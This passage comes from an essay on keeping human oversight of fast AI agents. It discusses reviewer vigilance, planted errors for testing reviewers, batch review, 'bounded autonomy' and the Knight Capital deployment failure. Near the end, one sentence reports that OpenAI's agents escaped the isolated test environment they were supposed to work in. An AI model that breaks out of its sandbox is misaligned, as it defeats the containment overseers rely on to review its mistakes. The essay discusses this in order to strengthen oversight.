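One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorize. This difference is real but doesn't rule out adaptation. Decades of research on automation support their claim about declining vigilance, but the evidence is weaker that people who supervise AI agents suffer a lasting loss of ability. For that claim, they rely partly on users' own accounts and on early studies of other tasks,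 including one that measured brain activity during essay writing.

They want to keep oversight, but with developers designing for the supervisor's needs and employers providing breaks, rotating staff and giving people regular practice without AI. They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and asking reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. The second idea should reduce the agent's influence on the reviewer, but it takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to a decision, an agent that keeps running at 10 actions per second takes 200 more actions. If the agent pauses instead, its proposed action is 20 seconds older when the reviewer approves it.

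People can therefore contribute more to fast systems by setting limits in advance, when they have time to think. Mitchell and colleagues also support this, under the name "bounded autonomy", meaning that the designer specifies what an agent may do without asking. Such rules become more useful as the number of agents grows. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon run thousands of agents and that human approval isn't always the recommended safeguard.

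### Work that can wait

Many deployed agents work on material that doesn't change while a person reads it, such as contract drafts and code. Bolling reports that by June 2026, agents accounted for 64% of the text that OpenAI's business customers generated with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and that their use had spread from software to legal work, sales, recruiting and marketing. Much of this work can wait for approval with little harm beyond the delay.

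The exposure calculation is misleading for such work. A coding agent that makes 900 bad edits in a private copy of a program has harmed nobody yet, and a reviewer can look at all the edits together and reject them at once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review because related changes are easier to judge together. An approval prompt is most useful when the work is about to take effect outside the private copy, where it becomes dangerous, such as when a company is about to install the program or an agent is about to send a rejection letter to a job applicant.

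However, the agent must be unable to act outside its private copy. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in an isolated test environment, where people would have had time to review their mistakes, but the agents found a way out.

Human review can also prevent fast failures if it happens before the fast system starts. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, five days before the router malfunctioned on the morning of August 1. A second technician could have spent hours checking the installation in that time. According to the SEC, a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the losses.
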